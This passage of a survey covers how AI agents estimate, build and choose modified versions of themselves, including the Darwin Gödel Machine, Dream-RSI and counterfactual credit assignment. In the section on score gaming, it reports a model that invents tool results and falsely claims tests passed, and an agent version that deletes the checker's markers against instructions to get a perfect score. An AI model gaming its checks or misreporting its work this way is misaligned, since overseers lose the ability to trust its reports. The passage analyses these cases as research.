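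*Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) applies the three steps to an agent based on Llama 3 8B that configures a mobile-phone base station. An operator describes what they want, the agent sets the number of devices and how they share the signal, and the network returns measurements of speed and delay. The paper estimates what the network would have done if the operator had asked for something else. The model's random numbers are on record but the chance conditions in the network are not, so Farzaneh and colleagues trained a neural network to infer those conditions from the settings and measurements. They then ran the changed request in a simplified simulator under the inferred conditions.

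Over 100 test cases, this gave an average error of 0.15 in speed and 0.35 in delay. Independently rerunning the changed request on the "real" network gave errors of 0.28 and 0.52. A rough simulator that approximately reproduced the original conditions was therefore more accurate than the true system under new ones. However, the "real" network was a detailed simulation, and Farzaneh and colleagues obtained the true answer by rerunning it from the same random seed. A physical network has no seed to reuse, so nobody could check the answer this way. Each case also involved only one configuration. In a long coding run, the first changed command would alter every later prompt, and the old random numbers would apply to different text.

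Sometimes nobody can rerun the agent, for example because its developer has deleted the weights. Déletang and colleagues illustrate this with an unknown agent that faces two rooms, each with a red and a green reward. With the right-hand gate open, it takes the red one. To work out what it would have done if the left-hand gate had been open, they assumed that every agent prefers red in both rooms or green in both rooms, and trained one of each kind. On that assumption, there was a 99% probability that the agent would have taken red again.

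But suppose a third, equally common kind takes red in the right-hand room and green in the left-hand one. The observation would fit this kind and the red-loving kind equally well, so the probability would fall to about 50%. Déletang and colleagues conclude that such claims have no meaningful basis without knowledge of a population of comparable agents.

### Replaying a search

Searches that try many candidate solutions leave especially rich records. From one such record, it may be possible to estimate how a different search strategy would have done, because the outcomes it needs may already be there. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Dream-RSI*, use this idea to let an agent improve the way it searches. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

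The system separates the agent that writes candidate solutions from the exploration policy, a program that decides which candidates to develop, how many to develop at once and when to stop. Only the exploration policy changes. Each attempt starts from the saved files of an earlier attempt or from the original files, so the attempts form a tree. The loop has three stages:

1. The current exploration policy directs a real search, and the system saves the tree with the score of every attempt.
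2. An agent rewrites the policy's code several times, and the system tests each version on all the saved trees. When a version chooses to continue an attempt, the replay reveals the next recorded attempt on that branch and its score.
3. The version with the best average replay score directs the next real search.

The replay score rewards a policy for finding good solutions early. In the simplest case, a policy that uses n of the B recorded attempts and reaches a fraction a of the best recorded score gets a × (B − n) / B. For example, a policy that reaches 90% of the best score after 30 of 110 attempts gets 0.9 × 80 / 110, or about 0.65. The full score combines results for five budget preferences and subtracts a penalty for running attempts one after another when they could run in parallel.

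Zheng and colleagues tried the system on nine tasks. In eight, they compared it with a search that kept its original exploration policy:

| Task | Result compared with a fixed exploration policy |
|---|---|
| Two graphics-chip programs (VGG16, LayerNorm) | Similar speed with 2.43 and 1.79 times fewer attempts |
| Two more (ConvDiv, ConvMax) | 2.09 and 1.44 times the speed with a similar number of attempts |
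| Sum-difference problem | 1.1454 against 1.1440 (higher is better) |
| Circle packing | The same result |
| Autocorrelation | 1.4564 against 1.4560 (lower is better) |
| Lasso, a statistical method, using Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average running time of 2,931 ms against 3,587 ms, with 317 attempts against 550 |

The Lasso average is misleading because the new program was much faster on one large dataset and slower on the other five. With Gemini 3.7 Flash as the agent, the new program was faster on five of the six datasets and took 1,879 attempts instead of 3,200.

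The ninth task was to improve the program around Claude Opus 4.8. The score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, rose from 72.5% to 80.9%. There was no fixed-policy search for comparison because running one would have cost over $100,000. The system measured candidates on the same 89 tasks throughout, so some of the gain may be luck.

These results suggest that the whole loop can reduce the number of attempts, but they don't show that the replay scores are accurate. Only the winning version is used in a real search, so nobody learns how the rejected versions would have done. Using all the saved trees gave a better ConvDiv program than using only the latest one (1.90 against 1.59), but that search took 786 attempts instead of 430.

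A replay contains only recorded attempts, so it can't show what would happen if a version continued a branch past the point where the original search stopped. It also can't credit a version for finding a better solution than the best one recorded, so it mainly rewards reaching known solutions efficiently.

Changing the order of attempts causes a less obvious error. In a real search, the agent must read all earlier proposals before it writes a new one. Suppose attempt 7 succeeds because it corrects a mistake the agent found in attempt 3, on another branch. A replayed policy can skip attempt 3 and still get credit for attempt 7's success. It then looks more efficient than it would be in a real search, where the agent might never have found the correction.

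### Forking real runs

Replay is much less reliable when the agent itself changes. Gonuguntla studied systems that switch between language models during a task, for example to give a difficult step to a stronger model. Researchers often evaluate such systems using records of each model's earlier answers. This works for single questions, but in a longer task the new model's first command can change everything that follows.

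To measure the effect, Gonuguntla forked runs of coding agents on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each fork starts 30% or 70% of the way through a recorded run. A program opens a fresh copy of the project, repeats the recorded commands up to that point and gives the model the conversation so far. Then either the other model or the original one continues. Forks continued by the original model are a control, because they show how much a run changes without a switch. Of the 11,702 repeated commands, 99.99% returned the same status code as before.

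The models were Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, both at temperature 0. The table gives the share of later commands that changed, counting insertions, deletions and replacements:

| Switch | Fork point | Changed in control forks | Changed after a switch | Recorded steps still valid after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small to large | 30% | 67% | 94% | 3% |
| Small to large | 70% | 49% | 75% | 34% |
| Large to small | 30% | 23% | 90% | 8% |
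| Large to small | 70% | 16% | 61% | 39% |

Switching models changed far more than chance did, and about three quarters of the early switches led to a different command at the first step. But the models also diverged from their own records in the control forks, even at temperature 0. The small model did so in over 90% of these forks and the large model in about half. The two models ran in different compressed formats, which may explain part of the difference. The same agent can therefore continue differently from the same point, so a recorded continuation in a replay like Dream-RSI's may be only one of many possible ones.

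In five forks, switching models also changed whether the agent solved the task. After three switches to the larger model, the agent solved tasks that the small model had failed, and after two switches to the smaller model, it failed a task that the large model had solved. None of the 359 control forks changed the outcome. This evidence is limited because the five cases come from only three tasks. If each task were equally likely to show a change in either kind of fork, all three would show it in the switched forks one time in eight. The models solved only 0 to 3% of tasks in their original runs, so there were few successes to gain or lose.

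Gonuguntla then tested forecasts from stitched logs, which assume that a switch will turn out the way the new model's own recorded run on the same task did. Nearly every run failed, so the forecasts were right for 97 to 100% of switches. They missed all three successes and predicted two that didn't occur. Always predicting failure would have made three errors in the 356 forecasts instead of five. Five cases are too few to show how often stitched logs are wrong in general, but errors are to be expected because the new model starts its recorded run from scratch, whereas after a switch it inherits another model's half-finished work.

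Forks work well for the test-suite rule if the surrounding program enforces it only at submission. Every earlier command stays the same, so the agent can fork old runs just before they submit. One fork runs the suite and lets the agent respond to the output, while a control fork continues without it. The agent can run several forks of each kind from the same point to estimate how much the suite changes the chance of success there. Some researchers use such comparisons as a training signal. If the rule is an instruction in the prompt, it may affect the agent's work from the first step, so the fork has to start there and can't reuse any of the old run.

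## Building modified versions and choosing between them

Forking old runs saves little when a change, such as a rewritten editing tool, affects an agent's work from the first step. The agent then has to build the changed version and find out whether it is better. In early theory, the agent had to prove that it was. Current systems run tests instead, but test scores can be misleading, especially when an agent tests many versions and keeps the one that scores highest.

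### From proof to testing

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after it has proved that the rewrite is worth making. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a proof searcher. It also holds axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its environment, and what it is trying to maximise. Typically this is the expected sum of its future rewards:

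u = E[r(t) + r(t + 1) + … + r(T)]

Here r(t) is the reward at time t, minus a penalty for computation, and T is the end of the machine's lifetime. The searcher tries programs that write proofs until one of them proves that making a particular rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code as it is. The machine then makes the rewrite, which may also replace the proof searcher.

If the machine leaves its code as it is, it keeps searching and may find a better rewrite later. It therefore skips a small improvement when waiting would be better. It can also prove what a program will do without running it, so it avoids the regress an agent faces when it tries to simulate its own decision exactly.

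The drawback is that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove. Schmidhuber explains that its axioms may be too weak, or that the proof may take more time or memory than the machine has. For an agent built on a language model, this excludes nearly every improvement. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding a tool that runs tests. A tool designed for one setup may confuse the agent in another. Whether it helps depends on the task and on how the model was trained, and nobody has axioms from which to derive the answer.

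Ren and colleagues describe a method from the 1990s, the success-story algorithm, which lets a system change its policy without first proving that the change will help. The algorithm later undoes changes that have not made the system gain reward faster over the long run. The Darwin Gödel Machine also tries changes without such proof, but it tests each one on a benchmark and keeps the earlier versions.

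### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The machine starts with one coding agent, whose only tools are a command line and an editor that overwrites whole files. The weights of the underlying model stay fixed, and only the code around it changes. A run produces 80 new versions, each in five steps:

1. The machine keeps an archive of every version that runs and can still edit code, including those that score badly.
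2. It picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring versions with high scores and few working children.
3. OpenAI's model o1 reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, along with the official tests. It proposes one general improvement, written like a feature request to a software project.
4. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code.
5. The machine tests the new version on 10 tasks and, if it can still edit code, on 50 more. On SWE-bench Verified, the strongest versions get another 140.

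The choice of parent in step 2 uses the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the version's success rate and n is its number of working children. A version that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 40% and has none gets 0.27, so the machine picks it 2.7 times as often. No version's weight ever reaches zero unless it solves every task.

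With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. With o3-mini doing the tasks, the best score on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark that covers several programming languages, rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. The modifications let the agent view and replace parts of a file, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best one. Two ancestors of the best version on SWE-bench scored lower than their own parents, so a system that discarded every setback would have lost them.

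Zhang and colleagues compared the full machine with three restricted ones:

| System | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full machine | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best-scoring version | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% |

According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), an earlier system, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, always builds on its best-scoring version, which makes the next edit. The archive clearly matters, since the machine without one made no progress on Polyglot. The evidence that better agents are also better at improving themselves is weaker. When the original agent made every edit, so that the editor never improved, the machine still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full machine. The full machine also spent about twice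 as much, and the table gives only one score for each restricted machine.

A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one version on 60 tasks cost $350 on SWE-bench and $5 on Polyglot. Every edit started from a proposal that o1 chose as a high-impact improvement, but only 51.3% of the new versions on SWE-bench kept the basic ability to edit code.

### A version that gamed its score

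Zhang and colleagues also used the machine to stop Claude 3.5 Sonnet from inventing tool results. When its context got very long, the model sometimes wrote a command and its output as ordinary text without running anything. In one case it reported that six tests had passed when none had run. To detect this, the surrounding program put special markers in the record whenever a tool ran. If Claude imitated a tool call, it would copy the markers into its own text, where a hidden checker could find them.

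One version scored 1.67 out of a possible 2 after its ancestors had improved the logging and tried ways of dealing with invented calls, such as removing them from the output. Another scored 2 after two edits. It had deleted the code that wrote the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Claude could still invent results, but the checker could not detect this because Claude had no markers to copy.

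A search that keeps the highest score will favour such a version over an honest one, and the more versions it tests, the more likely it is to find one. Testing the version on new tasks wouldn't expose the trick, because it would get a perfect score on those too. Hiding the checker from the versions made gaming less common, but the checker still relied on markers written by code that they could edit. A score would be safer if it depended on nothing that a version can change. For example, a separate program could run the tool calls and count them. Here the archive had saved the edited code, where the trick was visible.

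### Judging a version by its descendants

The Darwin machine is built on the assumption that the agents that code best are also the best starting points for further edits. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* reports that this is often wrong. A version can score well but improve little with further edits, while a lower-scoring one can have a structure that later edits build on. The Huxley machine therefore rates a version by the benchmark results of its descendants. The paper calls a version together with its descendants a clade, a term from biology.

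Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, set out the method formally. Let S be the number of tasks that a version and its descendants have solved, and F the number they have failed. To choose the next parent, the machine draws a random success rate for each version from the distribution

Beta(κ(1 + S), κ(1 + F))

and picks the highest draw. The distribution is centred near S / (S + F) and gets narrower as results accumulate, and κ controls how narrow it is. A version with few results can still draw a high number, so the machine keeps giving new versions a chance.

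Suppose version A solved 30 of 50 tasks and its four children solved 60 of 200. Version B solved 20 of 50, but its four children solved 110 of 200. The Darwin machine would pick A 2.7 times as often as B. The Huxley machine would combine each version's results with its children's, giving 90 of 250 (36%) for A and 130 of 250 (52%) for B. With κ = 1, it would almost always pick B.

The machine also hands out tests one task at a time instead of giving every working version the same set. It uses each version's own successes and failures to choose which to test next, and makes a new version only when

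(number of tests so far)^α ≥ number of versions

With α = 0.5, for example, it would need 400 single-task tests before going beyond 20 versions. It therefore focuses testing on the versions whose results matter most for the next choice.

The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, a machine with access to the true value of this descendant-based measure could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. A real machine can only estimate that value from the descendants made so far. A new version has none, so at first it is judged on its own results. The Decoder reports that the Huxley machine matched or exceeded human-designed agents on SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot with much less computing. Its best version, developed with GPT-5-mini, also matched the best officially verified human-designed agents on a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, when it ran on the larger GPT-5.

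### Comparing versions to find the next edit

Both machines base each edit on one failed run, and a single failure can have many causes. The Mendel Gödel Machine chooses what to edit in the same way as the Huxley machine, but it can also give the editor runs to compare. These may be the same version's runs on two different tasks, so that the editor can look for a recurring weakness, or the runs of two versions from different branches on the same task. If only one of those two versions solved the task, the failing version looks for what the other did differently and adapts that to its own code. The machine deliberately tests versions on tasks that others have failed, so that their records overlap.

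Liu and colleagues explain the expected benefit with a simple model. Suppose a task fails because one of the six parts of the agent's code it depends on is broken. An editor that picks one of the six at random finds the broken part one time in six. If a second failed task shares only two of those parts, including the broken one, an editor that picks between the two shared parts finds it half the time.

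The example works only if both failures have the same cause. If two different parts are broken, the parts that the tasks share may include neither. Comparing two versions can also mislead because one may have succeeded where the other failed by luck alone. Gonuguntla's control forks showed that the same agent can continue differently from the same point. The formal result avoids these problems by assuming that the comparisons are sound. In simulations, the Mendel machine beat both earlier machines whenever comparisons made an edit more likely to fix a fault, but the simulations assumed that advantage, so they aren't evidence that it exists.

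The benchmark results are stronger evidence. Changing only the code around the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised its score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 96.9% with the same code. Liu and colleagues also report consistent gains over the baseline methods on Polyglot and SWE-bench.

### The best of twenty equal versions

Suppose an agent builds 20 modified versions, each of which truly solves 50% of tasks, and tests each on 50 tasks. One version's observed score has a standard error of

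√(0.5 × 0.5 / 50) = 0.071

or about 7 points. The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The best observed score will therefore be about 50 + 1.87 × 7.1, or 63%. The chance that at least one version scores 60% or more is 88%. If the agent keeps the winner, its future success rate will be 50%.

This is a selection error. Each score is unbiased by itself, but the highest score is biased upwards because the agent chose it for being high. The error doesn't cancel when the agent compares the winner with its present version, whose success rate it may know from long use. If a solved task is worth 40 units, the winner appears to be worth 40 × 0.13, or about 5 units, more per task when it is actually worth no more. The agent could adopt a version that costs 4 units more per task and believe it had gained.

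Choosing the best can still be worthwhile if the versions really differ. The share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is roughly

(true spread)² / ((true spread)² + (noise)²)

with both measured as standard deviations. If the true success rates also have a spread of 7 points, half of the lead is real. The best of 20 versions will then score about 69% on average and truly solve about 59%. The agent gains 9 points, but expects 19.

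The Darwin machine's results fit this pattern, although Zhang and colleagues don't describe them that way. Its best version on the Polyglot benchmark scored 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but 30.7% on the full set of 225 tasks, which includes those 50. The original agent scored about 14% on both. If the best version solved the same 19 search tasks again, it solved about 29% of the other 175. Chance could produce a drop of this size, and the edits may also have suited the tasks whose failures prompted them.

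The Mendel machine's gain of over 42 points must come mostly from real changes, because selection error is too small to explain it. On 225 tasks the standard error is about 3 points, so the best of 80 equally good versions would score only about 8 points above their average by chance. The changes may still help more on Polyglot than on other work.

### Fresh tasks and paired comparison

The simplest remedy is to test the winner again on tasks that weren't used to choose it. In the example, its average score would fall back to 50%. This works only if the agent doesn't use the new scores to choose again. If it tests all 20 versions on the second set of tasks and keeps the best one, the error returns.

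Zhang and colleagues tested each modified agent on the benchmark it had not been developed on. The version developed on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of the Polyglot tasks, compared with 14.2% for the original agent. The version developed on Polyglot solved 24.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original, a difference that could be due to chance.

Changing an agent's underlying model also produces a different version of the agent, and tests whether earlier modifications still help. The code developed on SWE-bench with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on that benchmark from 19.0% to 59.5%, and o3-mini's from 23.0% to 33.0%. But the code developed on Polyglot with o3-mini added only about one point for either Claude model. Zhang and colleagues count both results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models, though one point on Polyglot is only two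 or three tasks. An agent that gets a new underlying model should therefore test its old modifications again.

Fresh tasks remove the bias but leave the noise. Comparing both versions on the same tasks reduces it. Suppose the winner and the old version both attempt 200 fresh tasks. The winner solves 16 that the old version fails, the old version solves 6 that the winner fails, and they agree on the rest. The winner leads by 5 points, with a standard error of

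√(16 + 6 − (16 − 6)² / 200) / 200 = 0.023

so the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 9.5 points. If each version had attempted a different set of 200 tasks, the standard error would have been about 5 points and the interval would have run from −5 to 15.

Pairing also shrinks the selection error during the search. The 63% figure comes from treating every task as a coin flip. Suppose instead that all 20 versions attempt the same 50 tasks, and that every version solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. Easy tasks then help every version equally, so scores differ only by the luck of each run, and the best score averages 58%. That is still 8 points too high, so an agent that pairs its comparisons also needs fresh tasks. At the Darwin machine's cost per task, running two versions on 200 fresh SWE-bench tasks would take about $2,300, roughly a tenth of what the search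 cost.

### Forecasting a version instead of building it

If an agent could forecast how a modified version would turn out, it could skip most of this work. Dream-RSI avoids new runs by replaying saved ones, but a version with new weights has no saved runs to replay. Training it may also take far more compute than testing it.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, tested whether language models can predict how training runs will go, using 682 real runs. Most came from public research projects, and 232 came from individual users of the Hugging Face model-sharing site. A forecaster receives the first 20% of a run's loss (prediction error) or reward curve, along with the settings, a description and parts of the training code. It then predicts the curve at eight later points. Because the forecast requires the first 20% of the run, it can save at most the remaining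 80%.

The simplest baseline repeats the last value seen. If R is the typical ratio of a forecaster's error to the error of that baseline, its skill is

S = 1 − R

A forecaster with a third of the baseline's error has a skill of 0.67, one that matches the baseline has 0, and one that does worse has a negative score. The study compared 11 language models with eight other methods, including curve fitters, general models for predicting number series, and predictors trained on past runs. The best curve fitter on loss curves was LC-PFN, a neural network that extrapolates a curve without any information about the experiment.

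| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve fitter |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining (loss) | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Finetuning (loss) | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Reinforcement learning (mostly reward) | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| Individual users' runs | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Most of the skill in predicting smooth loss curves requires no understanding of the experiment. The language models' advantage is largest on rewards, but it varies by model. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.43 on rewards, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best on finetuning, scored −0.15. None of the methods reliably spotted runs that would fail. Even when the failure was only 2% of the budget away, the best language models separated failing runs from healthy ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

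A test on Zhao and colleagues' own training runs comes closer to the question an agent faces. They trained 72 small models, half of them with a code change that froze part of the network after the first 20% of training. The forecasters saw training curves that ended before the change could affect them. Given a description of the change, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both picked the better run in all 36 pairs, whereas picking the run that was ahead at that point was right 46% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol predicted that the change would raise the loss by 0.098, and it rose by 0.116. Although this is strong evidence about that one forecast, all 36 pairs involve the same code change, so it is weak evidence of how well the models would predict the effects of other changes.

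The forecasts also saved training in some cases. In groups of comparable pretraining runs, GPT-5.6 Sol chose one run to continue after 20% of the budget had been used. The chosen runs ended close to the best in their groups. This took 34 to 43% less training than reaching a similar result by continuing whichever runs were ahead at the time. For finetuning and reinforcement learning, which an agent would be more likely to use on itself, the forecasts were no better than continuing the runs that were ahead.

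More information did not always help. Showing GPT-5.6 Sol three complete runs with similar settings cut its error by 39%, but adding the description and code lowered Claude Opus 5's skill on finetuning runs by 0.19. The clearest harm came when the models predicted an AI research agent's best score so far as it worked on a task. For a single run, neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Opus 5 did better than repeating the last value. Giving GPT-5.6 Sol the task description and settings raised its error by 27%, with a 95% interval from 18 to 41%. Settings from a different task did no worse than the right ones, so the model was not using them. These curves stay flat for long stretches, and the models predicted gains that did not occur.

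An agent deciding whether to continue a search like the Darwin machine's would face the same kind of curve. Several runs on the same task were more informative than one. GPT-5.6 Sol used the first 20% of all the runs on each task to rank the tasks by how much improvement was still to come. Its ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the true one, compared with 0.69 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.54 for the best method that didn't use a language model. Such rankings could help an agent decide where to search next, but not predict whether a particular version will be good.

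The study tests forecasts about training runs in general, not a model's knowledge of itself. No model had to predict how its own training would go or how training would change its behaviour. A small Qwen model that Zhao and colleagues trained on fewer than a thousand logged runs also matched Claude Opus 5 on loss curves, so the skill can come from ordinary records. Testing for privileged access would require running the cross-prediction test on forecasts of how a given finetuning would change a model.

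A loss forecast also doesn't predict how many tasks the finished agent will solve, so an agent would still have to test the versions it builds. Forecasts could let it build fewer versions, but choosing by forecast brings back the selection error. If an agent forecasts the effects of 20 changes and builds the most promising one, it will tend to pick a change whose forecast was too optimistic.

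## Learning from simulated failures

An agent that tests twenty versions of itself learns which one scored highest, but not which decisions caused the higher score. It can learn more from a failed run by asking what would have happened if it had acted differently at some step, then changing its policy to act that way next time. A policy that differs at one step is another version of the agent, so this is also self-simulation. The value of the lesson depends on who or what confirms that the other action would have worked. The earliest systems of this kind were robots, which could check by trying the action with their own bodies.

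### Robots that model their own bodies

*Resilient Machines Through Continuous Self-Modeling* (Bongard, Zykov and Lipson, 2006) describes a four-legged robot that had to work out its own structure by moving. According to The Future of Things' *Self Modeling Robot*, the robot began with random movements and recorded two tilt angles. It then formed several self-models, each a different guess about its body that could explain the readings. Next, it made the movement for which the self-models' predictions differed most. Artificial selection kept the self-models that best fitted the new reading, and the cycle repeated.

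Suppose three self-models predict tilts of 10, 11 and 10 degrees if the robot lifts a front leg, and −15, 5 and 20 degrees if it swings a back leg. The variance of the predictions is 0.2 for the first movement and 206 for the second. Lifting the front leg would teach the robot almost nothing, because all three self-models predict nearly the same result. If it swings the back leg and measures 18 degrees, it can discard the two self-models that predicted −15 and 5.

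The robot used its best self-model to plan a gait, then walked. When the researchers removed part of a leg, the tilts stopped matching the predictions, so the robot revised its self-models and planned a new gait. Bongard told Scientific American that earlier robots would have needed hundreds of thousands of trial movements to recover. A planetary rover that tried that many might damage itself further or fall off a cliff.

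In *Robots That Can Adapt Like Animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) simulated an intact six-legged robot to build a map of about 13,000 gaits, with a predicted speed for each, before any injury occurred. After an injury, the robot tried the gait with the highest predicted speed, measured its real speed and adjusted the predictions for similar gaits. In under two minutes, it found a gait that worked. The simulation did not include the injury, but the robot only needed the map to choose which gaits to try. In *Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves*, Hu, Lin and Lipson (2025) had a robot learn to predict its own shape and movement from short videos of itself. It could then plan movements, detect damage and recover from it.

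These self-models were easy to correct because a simple body takes few numbers to describe, such as the size of each part and where it joins the next, and a wrong prediction shows up within seconds as an error with a size and a direction. A coding agent has billions of weights, and its only sign of failure may be a single "failed" at the end of a long run. The methods for language-model agents therefore turn failures into advice that the agent reads later, or into changes to its weights, rather than trying to repair a self-model.

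### Rewriting a failed run

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, a method in which the model itself confirms the successes it imagines. ECHO extends hindsight experience replay, an older technique that treats a failed attempt at one goal as a successful attempt at whatever the agent reached instead. ECHO can also rewrite the steps in that attempt.

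In one case, an agent in a simple grid world failed to pick up a grey key but passed a grey star on the way. ECHO then prompted the model to summarise the run and list the objects that an agent could have picked up. For each object, the model wrote a short plan, such as going north from the start and then northeast to the star. ECHO saves these plans for later tasks. If it already has a plan for the same object, it keeps the shorter one.

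Hu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o in ten grid worlds, each with four rooms and four objects. In each world, the agent received 16 requests to pick up an object, with up to 64 steps for each. Everything returned to its starting place between requests, so a plan for reaching the star stayed useful. ECHO's average reward was 80% higher than that of ReAct, a basic agent that reasons before each action and keeps no memory between tasks, and 42% higher than that of the next best method. The other methods included Reflexion, which writes notes on how to improve, and Agent Workflow Memory, which saves summaries of successful runs only. After the failure with the key, Reflexion produced advice to improve spatial awareness, and Agent Workflow Memory saved nothing.

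To check the imagined plans, Hu and colleagues gave the agent 40 of them to carry out. It reached the object in 34 cases (85%, with a 95% interval from about 71% to 93%). Only two of the six failures came from impossible steps in the plan. In the other four, the agent departed from its instructions. The check had no control, so it doesn't show how often the agent would have reached the same objects without a plan.

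The grid world suits this method unusually well because the model had already seen the star and only had to turn an observation into directions. In a second test, the agent answered 248 questions by asking simulated colleagues in five organisations for information. ECHO was 4.6% less accurate than Reflexion, although both ECHO and Agent Workflow Memory used about 1.6 fewer messages per question than ReAct. No method was best in every organisation. For these tasks, ECHO stores an imagined final answer with the plan, so a wrong answer can mislead the agent later. The prompt includes an instruction to write nothing if the answer is unclear, but this is a weak safeguard because the models are overconfident about their own work.

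ECHO adds few model calls. It makes one call to summarise a grid-world run, one to list the goals and one for each goal, for a total of at most six if the agent saw all four objects, while the run itself can take 64. Hu and colleagues count only the calls that the benchmarks require and do not report token use, which also depends on how much the saved plans lengthen later prompts.

### Asking "What if this step is wrong?"

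*Counterfactual Self-Questioning for Stable Policy Optimization in Language Models* (Parab, 2026) uses imagined failures to update a model's weights. The model solves a mathematics problem, then generates a question about what would follow if the earliest doubtful step in its solution were wrong. It uses the question to write an alternative solution, and repeats this up to three times. The prompt attributes the original solution to "another model", so the exercise doesn't require self-knowledge.

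The reward for each solution is

R = correct + 0.7 × repair − 0.2 × drift

"Correct" is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key. "Repair" is 1 if an alternative is right and the original was wrong. "Drift" penalises solutions that change the problem or give no usable answer. Training makes solutions with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Suppose the original solution is wrong and one of two alternatives is right. The rewards are 0, 1.7 and 0, with an average of 0.57. The right alternative is 1.13 above the average and the other two solutions are 0.57 below it, so training reinforces the right one. The model imagines the error, but the answer key determines which solution it learns from. Parab calls the method verifier-free, which is true only in that it uses no separate model as a judge. Without the key, the model could just as well learn from errors it had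 invented. Parab reports that the model's critiques sometimes assume mistakes that don't exist or change the conditions of the problem.

The measured gains on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were small. With two alternatives per problem, accuracy rose by 2.4 points for Qwen2-0.5B (from 8.4% to 10.8%), about 2.5 points for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.2 points for Mathstral-7B. With three alternatives, Llama-3.2-1B gained only 0.9 points. Llama-3.2-3B gained 0.2 points with one alternative, the only setting Parab reports for it. In the abstract, Parab claims gains of 6.7 to 12.4 points across GSM8K and two harder sets of problems, but the paper's tables contain no gain that large and no results for the harder problems.

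It is also unclear what caused the gains. Parab describes the baseline in one place as the same training without critiques, and in another as ordinary prompting without reinforcement learning. If the second description is right, some of the improvement may come from training against the answer key rather than from the critiques. The method takes about four times as much computing as ordinary finetuning on worked examples.

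### Running the alternative

A program can restore a coding agent's project to an earlier state, force a different action and run the tests at the end. *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to decide which steps of a run deserve credit.

The method starts from group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning. The agent attempts each task eight times. If three attempts succeed, every step of a successful attempt gets a credit of 1 − 3/8 = 0.625, and every step of a failed one gets 0 − 3/8 = −0.375. In a failed attempt, a sensible search for the faulty file therefore gets the same negative credit as the edit that broke the patch.

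Counterfactual Rollout Replay (CRR) selects up to four steps in each run. At each one, it restores the files and conversation, has the model choose another action and lets it continue to the end. The credit for the original action becomes

credit = R − R′

where R is the result of the original run and R′ is the result of the fork, each 1 for success and 0 for failure. The other steps keep their ordinary credit. CRR chooses steps by the score

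H × (1 + 0.6 × type)

H measures how uncertain the model was about the action. The type value is 0 for reading a file, 0.25 for running selected tests, 0.75 for other shell commands and 1 for an edit. An edit therefore outranks reading a file unless the model was at least 1.6 times as uncertain about the reading.

In one example, an agent editing a validation function at step 6 made a typo in an error message, which caused a test to fail. In the fork, it wrote a slightly different edit without the typo, and the patch passed. The original edit received a credit of −1, even though most of the run had been sound.

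### How much one step mattered

Suppose an agent's run fails. A program restores it to just before step 6 and runs four continuations in which the agent takes a different action there. Three succeed. The estimated gain from the change is

3/4 − 0 = 0.75

so the original action gets a credit of −0.75.

With only four continuations, the exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate after the change runs from 19% to 99%. The original action's success rate of 0 is also uncertain, because it comes from a single run. That action might lead to success half of the time, and the run might have failed because of bad luck later on. In that case, the true gain would be only 0.25, even if the 75% were exact.

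The remedy is to run four control continuations that repeat the original action. If one of them succeeds, the estimated gain falls to 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5. The agent still has little evidence about this step. If the action made no difference, the four successes could fall among the eight continuations in 70 equally likely ways, and 34 of those (49%) would produce a gap at least this large in either direction.

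The estimate also applies to an agent that changes step 6 and otherwise keeps its current policy. Training may change later steps too, which can increase or eliminate the gain from changing step 6.

By default, CRR runs only one continuation per selected step, which is even noisier. In the example, the original action would get −1 three times in four and 0 otherwise. This is tolerable in training because the errors partly average out over as many as 96,000 forks, but an agent trying to work out why one particular run failed can't rely on such averaging. In a small test with four forks per run, the final score was 36.2% when the forks were spread over four steps and 35.0% when all four were used on one step. Li and colleagues trained each of these agents only once, so the difference may be due to chance.

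### What the forks achieved and cost

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B in several ways and tested it on SWE-bench Verified. The computing is in hours on one Nvidia H100 chip:

| Training | Tasks solved | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 36.4% | 188 |
| GRPO with a model that scores each step (SWE-TRACE) | 39.1% | 233 |
| CRR | 41.7% | 321 |

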